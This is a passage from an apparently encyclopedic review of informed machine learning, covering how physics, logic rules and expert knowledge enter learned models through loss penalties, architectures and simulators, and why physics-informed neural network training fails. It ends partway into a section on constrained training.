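# Informed machine learning: how scientific and expert knowledge is built into learned models

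## What informed machine learning is and how its methods are sorted

Informed machine learning trains a model on data together with prior knowledge about the problem from an independent source. This knowledge may be a law of physics, a symmetry, a rule of logic, the output of a simulator or the judgement of an experienced engineer. In the natural sciences, the approach is usually called knowledge-guided machine learning. Researchers use it mostly when data are scarce, or when a model fits its data well but gives answers that specialists know are impossible.

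One example recurs in this literature: predicting the temperature of a lake at each depth from quantities that are easier to observe, such as the temperature of the air above it. Measurements in the water itself are few. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2024), in *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning*, a review written from the side of the environmental sciences, point out that scientists monitor a handful of lakes closely and have no such programme for the great majority. Physics nevertheless settles one thing about every lake in advance. Denser water sinks, so density cannot decrease with depth: if depth d₁ is less than depth d₂, then the densities must obey ρ(d₁) ≤ ρ(d₂). Because the density of water depends on its temperature, any set of predicted temperatures implies a set of densities, and a prediction that puts heavy water on top of light water is wrong before anybody lowers a thermometer. (The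 rule is not simply that water gets colder further down. Fresh water is densest at about 4 °C, so under winter ice the coldest water lies at the top.)

### Learning from examples

The standard way to solve such a problem with data alone is supervised learning, in which a program receives many inputs with their correct outputs and searches for a function that maps inputs to outputs. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey whose definition of the field later authors have adopted, divides this process into four parts. The training data are the past cases, here weather readings paired with measured water temperatures. The hypothesis set contains all the functions the model could represent, and it is determined by the model's architecture and settings. If someone chooses a straight line, for example, no amount of data will produce a curve. The learning algorithm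 picks one function from that set, usually by minimizing a number called the loss, which usually measures how far the predictions are from the measurements. The result is the final model (the survey's term is "final hypothesis"), which then predicts cases that nobody has measured.

A constraint is a condition a solution must meet, such as the density inequality. A hard constraint allows no exceptions, while a soft constraint, or penalty, adds to the loss whenever the model breaks the rule, so training discourages violations without ruling them out. A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. In the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x², the temperature u at a point changes over time at a rate proportional to how sharply the temperature profile bends there.

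Scientists had process-based models of lakes long before they had neural networks. These models are written from scientific theory, usually as equations that a simulator solves. The General Lake Model is a leading example, and it handles the balance of heat and mass well. But scientists have to tune some of its parameters, such as water clarity, separately for each lake using observations that don't exist for most lakes.

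### The definition and its edges

Von Rueden and colleagues define informed machine learning as learning that draws on two kinds of information at once, data and prior knowledge. The knowledge must come from an independent source, have a formal representation, and enter the learning process explicitly. They use "knowledge" to mean validated information about how things relate to one another in some context, and they add that more formal knowledge is easier to integrate into a learning system.

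The conditions exclude many common practices. One is feature engineering, in which an expert decides which quantities to compute from the raw data and give to the model. A lake modeller might supply the average air temperature of the past week because water warms slowly. This choice draws on knowledge, but the knowledge is mixed with other design decisions and can't be supplied separately. Labelling data is excluded for the same reason. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) also excludes feature engineering. In the earlier preprint of their survey, von Rueden and colleagues also exclude models that learn from simulated data alone, because the definition requires two sources of information and such models have only one. They exclude standard active learning too, where the program chooses which examples a person should label next, because the person contributes only labels.

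These boundaries are not sharp. The survey gives the convolutional network, the long-established design for image recognition, as an example of knowledge in the hypothesis set, because its structure reflects the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Yet the survey also describes knowledge intertwined with the choice of hypothesis set as the mark of conventional machine learning, so an engineer who picks a convolutional network out of habit could be doing either informed or conventional machine learning. The requirement of a formal representation is loose as well, since one of the survey's eight representations is human feedback, which the 2021 overview describes as a more informal way of supplying knowledge. A workable test is whether somebody could write the knowledge down on its own and replace it without redesigning everything else. This is close to von Rueden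 and colleagues' reason for making the distinction, which is that knowledge kept separate can enter through an interface, perhaps one day an automated one.

### Older than its name

Weather forecasters have combined theory and data since the 1950s. Their method, data assimilation, uses statistical methods and a physical model of the atmosphere to estimate the atmosphere's state from indirect observations. Von Rueden and colleagues consider it a well-established variant of informed machine learning, in daily operational use.

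Artificial intelligence researchers at first worked on encoding knowledge and learning from data separately. Until the 1980s the dominant systems reasoned with hand-written symbolic rules, and in the 1990s attention moved to neural networks that learned from examples. A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the weighted signals it receives, subtracts a threshold, and outputs a number close to one if the result is well above zero and close to zero if it is well below. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) built a network from rules and then trained it. Their method, KBANN, gives each conclusion in a set of rules its own unit and turns each dependency into a connection.

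For the rule "A holds if B, C and D hold and E does not", the unit for A receives connections of weight 4 from B, C and D and of weight −4 from E. Its threshold is (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions that must be true, so P is 3 and the threshold is 10. When B, C and D are true and E is false, the incoming signals add up to 12, two more than the threshold, and the unit's output is about 0.88. If any condition fails, the sum is at most 8 and the output at most 0.12. Where several alternatives can each establish a conclusion, the threshold is 2, so any one of them is enough. The untrained network therefore gives the same answers as the rules.

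KBANN next extends the network so that it can learn what the rules left out. It adds inputs that an expert considers relevant, extra units if the user asks for them, and zero-weight connections between neighbouring layers. It also shifts every weight by a tiny random amount. Training on labelled examples then adjusts the whole network, including the weights that came from the rules, so the data can override the rules.

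Towell and Shavlik tried the method on two problems in DNA analysis. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes, in 106 sequences of 57 letters each, 53 of which were promoters. The rules came from the biological literature and, applied as written, recognised none of the promoters. The second was to find the boundaries at which a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence. Here 23 rules classified 61% of the examples correctly, largely because they so often gave the result "no boundary", which was correct for half the examples. Networks that started from these poor rules nevertheless outperformed six methods that learned from examples only, and the difference was statistically significant in almost every comparison. They also outperformed two hybrid systems that revised the rules directly without turning them into a network. Their advantage over an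 ordinary neural network shrank as the number of training examples grew.

The evidence is limited to two datasets from one area of biology, and the comparison was with methods available in 1994. Still, the promoter result shows what knowledge can contribute. The rules failed to classify individual sequences reliably, but they identified which positions in the DNA matter and which combinations to look for. A network trained on about a hundred examples would probably not have found all of that without them.

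In the 2000s similar work followed on support vector machines, then the leading method of classification. A 2017 perspective article proposed "theory-guided data science" as a programme for the sciences, and Karpatne and colleagues date the present wave of research from it. Physics-guided neural networks, developed to model lake temperature, and physics-informed neural networks, developed to solve differential equations, appeared the same year. "Physics-guided", "science-guided" and "physics-informed" machine learning all refer to the same broad aim, which makes the literature awkward to search. "Physics-informed machine learning" may also mean the entire field, while a "physics-informed neural network" is one particular method. Von Rueden and colleagues introduced "informed machine learning" as an attempt at an umbrella term, and published the journal version of their survey in 2023. *Introduction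 and Overview* (Bauckhage, Schulz and von Rüden, 2025), the opening chapter of a book on the subject, still sorts the book's contributions by a taxonomy of informed machine learning.

### Three questions about any method

That taxonomy asks where the knowledge comes from, what form it takes, and at which of the four parts of learning it enters.

The journal version of the survey lists three sources of knowledge. Scientific knowledge includes engineering and mathematics, and experiments have usually validated it explicitly. World knowledge is what almost everyone knows, such as that birds have feathers, and the survey also places linguistics here. Expert knowledge is held by a particular group of experienced people, such as physicians, and tends to be informal. The preprint also listed the social sciences as a fourth source. Von Rueden and colleagues acknowledge that the categories can overlap.

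Their second question has eight answers. The right-hand column of the table shows which part of learning each kind of knowledge most often enters in the papers they surveyed.

| Representation | Example | Usual point of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equations (including inequalities) | Nothing travels faster than light: v ≤ c | Learning algorithm |
| Differential equations | The heat equation | Learning algorithm or hypothesis set |
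| Simulation results | Pictures of simulated traffic scenes | Training data |
| Spatial invariances | An object in an image keeps its identity when it rotates | Hypothesis set |
| Logic rules | If an animal flies and lays eggs, it is a bird | Hypothesis set or learning algorithm |
| Knowledge graphs (networks of concepts and relations) | "Man" linked to "shirt" by "wears" | Hypothesis set |
| Probabilistic relations | A diagnosis makes certain readings on a patient monitor more likely | Learning algorithm |
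| Human feedback | A person rates the actions of a program as it learns a task | Learning algorithm |

Much of the work follows one of a few routes from knowledge source to learned model. Researchers write scientific knowledge as an equation and add it to the loss as an extra term; the survey's examples include the density rule for lakes. They also build scientific knowledge into simulators, whose output enlarges the training data. They turn facts about language or everyday objects into logic rules that shape the network, as in KBANN. Expert knowledge mostly takes the form of probabilistic relations or feedback, which von Rueden and colleagues find reasonable because both allow for informal and uncertain knowledge.

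In the preprint's table of papers, the hypothesis set has 44 entries and the learning algorithm around 50, while the final model has eight. None of those eight involves logic rules, differential equations, invariances or human feedback. In principle, though, anyone with a rule can check a finished model's predictions against it and discard or flag those that break it. The survey covers work published by 2019 and is not presented as complete, so the small number of entries does not show how useful such checks are. Some other gaps result from how the taxonomy classifies papers. No paper is listed as bringing in differential equations through the training data, because training on an equation's numerical solution is classified under simulation results.

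The reason for adding knowledge varies with where it is added. The survey found that better predictive performance is the most common aim overall, but researchers who add knowledge to the training data mainly want to manage with less data, and those who apply it to the final model mainly want the model to conform to what people already know. The Lamarr Institute's *Informed Machine Learning*, an introduction for general readers, recommends generating more examples when data are scarce and a good simulator is available, and validating a model against something like a knowledge graph to make it safer. For either purpose, it also suggests considering a knowledge-based term in the loss.

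### Imperfect knowledge and shared control

The logic rule in the table, which the preprint quotes from an earlier paper, is false, because bees also fly and lay eggs. A taxonomy that defines knowledge as validated information has no category for false rules. The scheme of Karpatne and colleagues adds something on this point.

Their first dimension is the quality of the knowledge, which ranges from perfect and complete to imperfect and partial. Knowledge is perfect and complete when exactly known equations describe every process in the system. The learned model is then mainly a faster way to solve them. Knowledge is partial when it omits some processes, and imperfect when some of its terms are approximations. It can have either defect without the other. The density rule is perfect but very partial, because it holds in every lake but leaves nearly everything about the temperature undetermined.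 A climate simulator that covers the whole atmosphere on a coarse grid is complete but imperfect, because it only approximates clouds and eddies smaller than a grid cell.

The second dimension is how much of the prediction comes from a simulator and how much from a learned model. At one end, which Karpatne and colleagues call process-centric, the simulator produces the prediction, and the learned part only sets the simulator's parameters or corrects some of its terms. At the other end, a learned model produces the prediction, and scientific knowledge guides its design or training. In between are hybrids, such as a network that learns a simulator's error and adds a correction to the simulator's output.

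A third dimension, the method, overlaps most with von Rueden's points of entry. The 2024 review lists changes to the learning algorithm, changes to the architecture, and pretraining, in which a network learns from simulated data and then adjusts to real observations. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, a three-page summary from 2026, Karpatne, Jia and Kumar replace pretraining with the broader category of representation learning and add post-training, which means adjusting a trained model with scientific knowledge or steering it as it produces answers.

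The same work can therefore be classified differently. The review by Karpatne and colleagues treats pretraining on a simulator's output as a separate method, whereas the survey by von Rueden and colleagues would put it under training data. The survey places a network that estimates the unknown parameters of a differential equation under the hypothesis set, as part of a hybrid architecture, but the review classes it as process-centric because the equation still makes the prediction. Post-training is close to the survey's final-model category but does not match it, because post-training may change the model and a check on a finished model does not.

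They also disagree about what belongs to the field. A scheme for the sciences has no clear place for world knowledge or human feedback. But Karpatne and colleagues include neural operators, networks that solve a whole family of differential equations, and mark the use of the equations in the loss as optional. The preprint of the survey excludes methods like a neural operator trained without that term, only on a numerical solver's output. The narrower definition is more useful for asking what prior knowledge adds to data, because such a network has no separate body of data for the knowledge to add to.

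For someone choosing a method, though, the quality of the knowledge probably matters more than the distinctions between these categories. There is little reason to let a model violate an exact equation. For an approximate one, Karpatne and colleagues recommend adjusting the weight of its term in the loss, so that training can balance fit to the equation against fit to the measurements.

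## Penalties for breaking equations or rules

The most direct way to use a piece of knowledge is to add a penalty to the loss, because the data and the network can stay as they are. *Machine Learning with Physics Knowledge for Prediction* (Watson, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists such changes to the loss, along with structured models and data augmentation, as ways to build physics into a learned model.

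Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, the study that introduced the density penalty for lakes, write the general objective as a sum of three parts:

total loss = label error + λ × complexity + λ_phys × knowledge term

The label error is the average squared difference between the predictions and the measurements. The complexity part is ordinary regularisation. It grows with the size of the network's weights and so discourages overfitting, in which a model matches its training cases closely but predicts new ones badly. The modeller chooses the two λs to set how much each part counts.

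If an equation is written as G = 0 and an inequality as H ≤ 0, where G and H combine the predicted quantity with other physical quantities, the knowledge term is G² + max(0, H). Predictions that satisfy both add nothing to the loss, and larger violations of either add more.

Neither G nor H contains a measured value of the quantity the model predicts, so the modeller can compute the knowledge term for any input, including the many lake days with a weather record but no water temperature measurement. This makes the method attractive when labels are scarce. It also limits what the term can do alone, since a model that predicted 4 °C at every depth every day would satisfy the density rule perfectly, and only the label error would penalize it.

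### The lake experiment

To apply the rule, Karpatne and colleagues convert each predicted temperature Y, in °C, into a density in kilograms per cubic metre:

ρ = 1000 × [1 − (Y + 288.9414)(Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (Y + 68.12963))]

If the network predicts 10 °C at one depth and 12 °C at the next depth down, the formula gives densities of about 999.73 and 999.53. The upper water is denser by about 0.20, which is the penalty for this pair of depths. If the two temperatures are swapped, the difference becomes −0.20 and the penalty is zero. In winter, water at 1 °C may lie above water at 3 °C without any penalty, because the upper water is less dense (about 999.93, compared with 999.99 below). The full knowledge term averages the penalty over all pairs of neighbouring depths and all dates.

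The study covered two lakes, Mille Lacs in Minnesota and Mendota in Wisconsin, with 7,072 and 13,543 temperature readings spread over about 35 years. For each lake, the models were trained on 3,000 readings from the start and end of the period and tested on the middle. The penalty used a much larger set of points, one for every half metre of depth on every day, or about 300,000 for Mille Lacs and 663,000 for Mendota.

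The network was small, with three hidden layers of 12 units. Its inputs were eleven quantities such as air temperature, wind speed and the day of the year, plus the temperature predicted by the General Lake Model. Physics therefore entered through both the simulator's output and the penalty. To separate their effects, Karpatne and colleagues also trained the same network without the penalty. They trained every network 50 times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

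| Model | Test error, Mille Lacs (°C) | Test error, Mendota (°C) | Share of days that break the density rule, Mille Lacs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Lake Model alone | 1.69 | 2.77 | Almost none |
| Network without physics | 1.18 | 2.07 | About 73% |
| Network with the simulator's output | Below 1.18 | 1.93 | About 72% |
| The same network with the penalty | 0.73 | 1.79 | Close to 0 |

On Mendota, the simulator's output lowered the error by 0.14 °C and the penalty lowered it by another 0.14 °C. Karpatne and colleagues emphasize a larger drop on Mille Lacs, where the full model's error was 0.96 °C lower than the simulator's. More than half of that drop did not come from the penalty, since a network with no physics in it had already reached an error of 1.18 °C.

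The penalty's effect on consistency was far greater. On 2 October 2012, for instance, the unpenalised network came close to the measurements from Mille Lacs, which covered only three depths, but below six metres it predicted that the water became less dense with depth. Test error can't reveal such a fault where there are no readings to compare with.

The researchers computed the near-zero violation rate on the same grid of days and depths where training had applied the penalty. The rate therefore shows that training reduced the penalty, but not how the model would behave in a later year or another lake. Their definition also counts a slight inversion the same as a large one.

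The penalty's benefit to accuracy did not keep growing as labels became scarcer. It was clearest at 1,250 and 1,500 training readings. At 800 readings, the networks with and without the penalty had similar errors, though only the penalised one still obeyed the rule. That seems reasonable, because the rule restricts the order of the layers but not their temperatures.

### An equation as the whole lesson

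A differential equation, together with the starting state and the conditions at the edges, often determines the answer completely. A network can then be trained on the penalty alone, without any measurements. This is the idea of the physics-informed neural network, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) developed in its modern form in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*. In *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026) trace the idea back to papers from 1994 and 1998.

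Suppose a rod stretches from x = 0 to x = π. Its ends stay at temperature zero, and its initial temperature is sin x, so it starts out warmest in the middle. With diffusivity α = 1, the heat equation is ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x². Training then goes as follows.

1. The network takes a position x and a time t and returns a temperature u(x, t). It is itself the candidate solution, a long formula with adjustable weights.
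2. Software finds ∂u/∂t and ∂²u/∂x² by automatic differentiation. A network is a chain of simple operations, and the software applies the chain rule of calculus to each in turn, so the derivatives are exact apart from rounding.
3. At a set of sampled positions and times, usually called collocation points, the program computes the residual r = ∂u/∂t − ∂²u/∂x², which is the amount by which the candidate fails the equation. It squares the residuals and averages them.
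4. Two more terms measure how far the candidate is from sin x at the start and from zero at the ends of the rod. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of all the terms, and the program returns to step 2.

The function e^(−t) sin x is the correct answer. Its time derivative and its second space derivative are both −e^(−t) sin x, so the residual is zero everywhere. The function e^(−2t) sin x has the right starting profile and end values but decays too quickly. Its time derivative is −2e^(−2t) sin x and its second space derivative is −e^(−2t) sin x, which leaves a residual of −e^(−2t) sin x. In the middle of the rod at the start, the residual is −1, and its square adds 1 to the sum over the sampled points.

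The function u = 0 also has zero residual everywhere, and it is correct at both ends. Only the starting condition rules it out.

The teaching example in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates the procedure with a network of only two hidden layers of three units each. It uses 30 collocation points and 15,000 rounds of training, with a separate grid of 500 points to check the result.

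If measurements exist, the loss also includes an ordinary label error. Training can then adjust an unknown constant in the equation, such as the diffusivity, along with the network's weights. This use fits von Rueden and colleagues' definition of informed machine learning, which requires both data and knowledge. Solving a fully specified equation is closer to conventional numerical analysis, with a network as the formula for the solution. Most research on training failures nevertheless concerns this second use, where researchers can compare the network's output with a known solution.

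### Why training goes wrong

The method can fail even on simple textbook equations. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) examined several, including the convection equation ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, whose solutions move at speed β without changing shape. A solution that starts as sin x is sin(x − βt) at time t. Their network learned this solution for small β, but for β above 10 its error approached 100% of the solution's size.

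The network could represent the solution, because Krishnapriyan and colleagues got it to do so by changing only the training, not the architecture. They first trained it with a low speed β in the equation, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for a slightly higher speed, and so on. The relative error fell from 90% to 2% at β = 30 and from 96% to 5% at β = 40. On a reaction–diffusion equation, they had the network solve one short time interval after another instead of the whole period at once, which reduced the error in the hardest case from 96% to less than 2%. They concluded that the penalty had made the loss too hard to minimise. Giving the penalty less weight made the task easier, but the solutions then no longer satisfied the equation.

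Later work has described several separate difficulties. One is that the parts of the loss pull with unequal force. The gradient of a loss records how it changes as each weight changes, and a basic optimiser follows the gradient of the sum. He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, express the imbalance as a ratio:

‖∇L_residual‖ / (‖∇L_boundary‖ + ‖∇L_initial‖) ≫ 1

In the convection equation with β = 50, an error of 0.1 in the slope ∂u/∂x can add (50 × 0.1)² = 25 to the squared residual at a point, while an error of 0.1 in the starting temperature adds only 0.01. Training therefore reduces the equation's residual and neglects the conditions that single out one solution.

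The gradients can also point in opposing directions, so a step that improves one term worsens another. *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow* (2026) measures this with a score from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (perfect agreement), and links falling scores to the later part of training, when the easy improvements have run out. *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. Once the residual is small, the weights lie near a valley of functions that almost solve the equation, and a step towards the right boundary values will generally climb partly up the valley's side, raising the residual.

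Valleys like this slow training even when the terms don't conflict. If the loss is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, a step short enough to be safe in the steep directions makes hardly any progress along the flat ones. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned.

Trivial solutions are another problem. *ProPINN* (2025) points out that the all-zero function satisfies the convection equation if one ignores the initial and boundary conditions. Information about the true profile exists only at the edges of the domain, and training has to carry it into the interior. *Curriculum Learning of Physics-Informed Neural Networks based on Spatial Correlation* (2026) describes three ways this can fail: the interior collapses to nearly zero, the edge information never arrives, or it arrives distorted.

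### Competing explanations and better optimisers

A network that outputs zero over most of the domain must still fall from sin x to zero somewhere, and there it violates the equation badly. Yet the loss of a failed network can be close to zero. Two explanations from the past two years lead to different remedies.

In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to rounding. Neural networks normally compute with about seven significant digits (32-bit numbers). The usual optimiser for these problems, L-BFGS, stops once its steps produce only changes within a small tolerance, and rounding to seven digits can make it stop too soon. In their experiments, the convection network failed from each of 2,000 random starting points. But when they continued training a failed network for 2,000 iterations with about sixteen digits (64-bit numbers), the loss fell slightly and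 the error fell steeply. If the network had been stuck in a separate local minimum, the loss would have had to rise first.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that in failed networks the residual was small at the collocation points and large elsewhere, so the network had in effect memorised the points where it was checked. (Penalties for shape rules such as monotonicity also leave the space between points unchecked.) On the wave equation, 64-bit training had succeeded with 10,201 collocation points but failed with 144. It succeeded with the same 144 points when they added a penalty on the slope of the residual, which keeps a residual that is small at one point small nearby. With both the slope penalty and 64-bit numbers, a plain network reached errors more than ten times smaller than those of the best earlier methods on four standard failure cases.

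He and Yuan tested the precision remedy against another proposal from 2025, which replaces the plain network with one designed for sequences and adds an "alignment" term to the loss. That term penalises the network when overlapping stretches of a sequence give different predictions for the same point. He and Yuan fixed their main criteria before most of the runs and called a run successful if its relative error was below 0.05. The medians in the table come from the five errors they report for each case.

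| Network | Digits | Convection, β = 50: successes, median error | Reaction: successes, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32-bit | 0 of 5, 0.896 | 0 of 5, 0.979 |
| Plain | 64-bit | 1 of 5, 0.077 | 1 of 5, 0.059 |
| Sequence | 32-bit | 0 of 5, 1.361 | 3 of 5, 0.031 |
| Sequence | 64-bit | 0 of 5, 1.312 | 4 of 5, 0.034 |
| Sequence with alignment | 32-bit | 2 of 5, 0.386 | 5 of 5, 0.022 |
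| Sequence with alignment | 64-bit | 3 of 5, 0.026 | 5 of 5, 0.026 |

He and Yuan conclude that neither remedy can replace the other. The convection results support this, since the sequence network was useless there until they added the alignment term. However, their success counts understate how much higher precision helped the plain network. Several 64-bit runs narrowly missed the threshold, and with a threshold of 0.1, four of five runs would have succeeded on convection and all five on reaction. Chance also has a large effect on the results. With the same starting seed, one of the aligned convection runs had an error of 0.0498 with 32-bit numbers and 1.287 with 64-bit numbers.

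von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026), in *PINNeval*, might seem to contradict the precision account, because they found that 64-bit numbers alone brought no measurable gain. But they tested this with a different optimiser, SOAP, to which the argument about L-BFGS's stopping test does not apply. What helped was a second stage of training with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates how the loss curves from the way its gradient changes and so can take long steps in flat directions and short ones in steep directions. Such methods need the extra digits.

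Across nine equations, the two-stage training of a small plain network had a lower median error than a larger specialised network trained with SOAP alone, and was faster on all of them. On the heat equation, the error fell from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ and the running time from 49 minutes to 7. For the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, in which a heavy fluid sinks through a lighter one, the errors were almost the same. The quasi-Newton stage by itself reduced the error by a factor of up to 17,000.

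von Bargen and colleagues also looked again at popular remedies that leave the optimiser alone. Fresh random collocation points did about as well as most schemes that concentrate points where the residual is large, and often better. For the balance between loss terms, a method that adjusts the weights according to the size of each gradient was best on five equations, and fixed weights were best on three. Two other balancing schemes failed outright on some equations. (Whether a weighted sum is the right tool in the first place is a separate matter.)

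The most accurate results come from Webb and colleagues, who use a Gauss–Newton method. The method calculates how each residual responds to the weights, and they randomly compress the result to keep the computation manageable. On Burgers' equation, a standard test in which a sharp front forms, they reached a relative error of 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in under six minutes, compared with an earlier best of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ in 48 minutes. On the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the error fell from 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷.

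Webb and colleagues write that for such networks "overfitting is not a genuine concern", the opposite of what Andersen and Matsubara found. The number of collocation points may explain much of the disagreement. Webb's method is designed to use very many, which leaves little room between them for a large residual, whereas Andersen and Matsubara deliberately used few. Anyone unsure which case applies can compute the residual at fresh points, which takes little computation and needs no known solution.

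Better optimisers don't always help. *Warped Numerical Calabi-Yau Metrics* (2026), a study of geometries used in string theory, reports that L-BFGS took four times as long per pass through the data as the ordinary optimiser Adam and barely improved the loss. Even with SOAP, an optimiser that already reduces conflicts between the loss terms, *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) reports lower errors after correcting those conflicts in the final weight update as well as in the gradients. The theory covers simpler cases than the experiments. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) analyses Newton and Gauss–Newton training for linear equations and networks with very many units.

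So the failures of 2021 were largely failures of training, and much of the trouble now has a remedy. But neither von Bargen's nine equations nor those in Webb's main results include the fast convection problem, and He and Yuan still had failures on it in 2026. Nearly all these comparisons are also between one network and another, and weak baselines are a known problem in studies that compare networks with conventional solvers. People with noisy measurements and an approximate equation have no use for an error of 10⁻¹⁴, but they do need to know whether training can settle on an entirely wrong solution while the loss looks fine.

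### Turning a logic rule into a penalty

Training needs a quantity that changes gradually. An equation has a residual that can be large or small, but a logic rule is either true or false. One option is fuzzy logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1. The result then depends on how the rule is written. If "and" means multiplication and A has the value 0.8, then "A" scores 0.8 while "A and A", which means the same thing, scores 0.64.

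Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid this by asking how probable it is that the rule holds. Suppose the network has n yes-or-no outputs and gives output i the probability pᵢ of being true. Imagine drawing each output at random, independently, with those probabilities. The semantic loss of a rule is the negative logarithm of the probability that the draw satisfies it:

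L = −log Σ (over all cases that satisfy the rule) Π (over outputs true in that case) pᵢ × Π (over outputs false in that case) (1 − pᵢ)

Suppose a  picture must be labelled as exactly one of "car", "bus" and "lorry", and the network gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The chance of drawing only "car" is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. For only "bus" it is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054, and for only "lorry" 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014. The rule holds with the sum of these probabilities, 0.572, so the loss is −ln 0.572 = 0.559. Training can reduce the loss by raising the probability of "car" and lowering the other two. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.02, the loss is about 0.09.

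That calculation doesn't use a label, so the loss is also about 0.09 if the network gives 0.95 to "bus" and 0.02 to each of the others. The rule trains the network to give one class a high probability and the others low ones, but it needs labelled examples to learn which class is correct.

Xu and colleagues added this term to ordinary image classifiers trained on many pictures, few of which were labelled. With 100 labelled images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the term raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With 100 labelled pictures of clothing, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. When every image had a label, the term made almost no difference.

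Most of the gain on the digits probably has little to do with logic. An older method that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled images, without using any rule, reached 96.3%. Knowing that each image shows exactly one digit adds little information, and its main use here is to let the model learn from unlabelled images.

Two further experiments used more complex rules. In one, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections missing, and the rule required its output to be a valid path. In the other, it predicted how people would rank four kinds of sushi, and the rule required a proper ranking. The semantic loss raised the share of valid outputs from 7% to 70% for paths and from 3% to 55% for rankings. The share of completely correct answers rose from 6% to 29% for paths and from 1% to 14% for rankings. The share of correct individual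 yes-or-no outputs fell by about three percentage points in both experiments, because the network now had to make its outputs consistent with one another.

Even after training, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were invalid, as expected with a soft constraint. The loss can also take a lot of computation. "Exactly one of three" has only three cases to add up, but a rule about paths has a great many. Xu and colleagues translate the rule in advance into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the loss and its gradient quickly. Some rules are too hard to translate exactly.

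### Independent outputs

The formula treats the outputs as independent draws. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes networks overconfident ("neurosymbolic" refers to systems that combine neural networks with logic). Suppose exactly one of A and B is true and the evidence favours neither. The network should then give "A only" and "B only" a 50% chance each. Independent outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 can't express this, since they also give a 25% chance to both being true and 25% to neither, and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The loss reaches zero only if the network assigns certainty to "A only" or to "B only". Van Krieken and colleagues also prove that losses of this kind are hard to minimise, because their lowest points are usually disconnected from one another.

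*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that these conclusions depend on a non-standard version of the semantic loss that leaves out negative examples (those for which the formula is false). In its experiments, the independence assumption helped by preventing one of several permitted answers from crowding out the rest during training.

The reply weakens the claim that assuming independence harms learning in practice. In the two-output case, however, there is still no pair of independent probabilities that can represent an even choice between A and B. This limit matters little to a user who wants only the most likely valid answer, but a doctor who needs to know that two diagnoses are equally likely should not rely on such a network's confidence.

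### Right answers from wrong concepts

The other objection is that a network can satisfy a rule while misidentifying the concepts in it. In many neurosymbolic systems, a network recognises concepts in an image and a fixed rule turns them into a decision, but the training labels cover only the decision. Suppose a driving system has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that calls every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian will still stop at exactly the right times, so it satisfies the rule and reaches the lowest possible loss.

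Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective, so a better optimiser will not remove them. The fault stays hidden until somebody uses the concepts elsewhere, for example in a new rule to sound the horn for pedestrians only. The names make this worse because, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes, people expect a symbol called "pedestrian" to mean pedestrian, and nothing in the training ensures that it does.

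*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) gives counterexamples to the older view that good knowledge leads to good concepts and that any exceptions are accidents of learning. One plausible remedy is to prevent arbitrary concepts by requiring that the network can reconstruct the input image from them, but in one experiment the wrong concepts passed this test too. The driving case shows why, since swapping the concepts' names loses no information about the image.

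*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a more useful answer by tracing shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. "Pedestrian or red light" means the same thing if the two concepts are swapped, so a model can't learn to tell them apart from stop-or-go labels alone, however many it has. The paper treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding every assignment of meanings that meets all the conditions. If there is more than one, the designer needs another rule that treats the concepts differently, or some labels for the concepts themselves. In this example, a few pictures of an empty crossing labeled "red light, no pedestrian" would be enough to penalize the swap.

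## Fixed penalties or true constraints in training

The lake experiment required someone to choose λ_phys, the weight of the density penalty. A lake scientist could probably say how large a density inversion is tolerable, but not whether λ_phys should be 1 or 100, because the only way to learn a weight's effect is to train the network with it. The alternative is to state the tolerable level and let the training procedure adjust the weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position*, an essay last revised in October 2026, that deep learning should work this way whenever a requirement is non-negotiable.

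The two approaches solve different problems:

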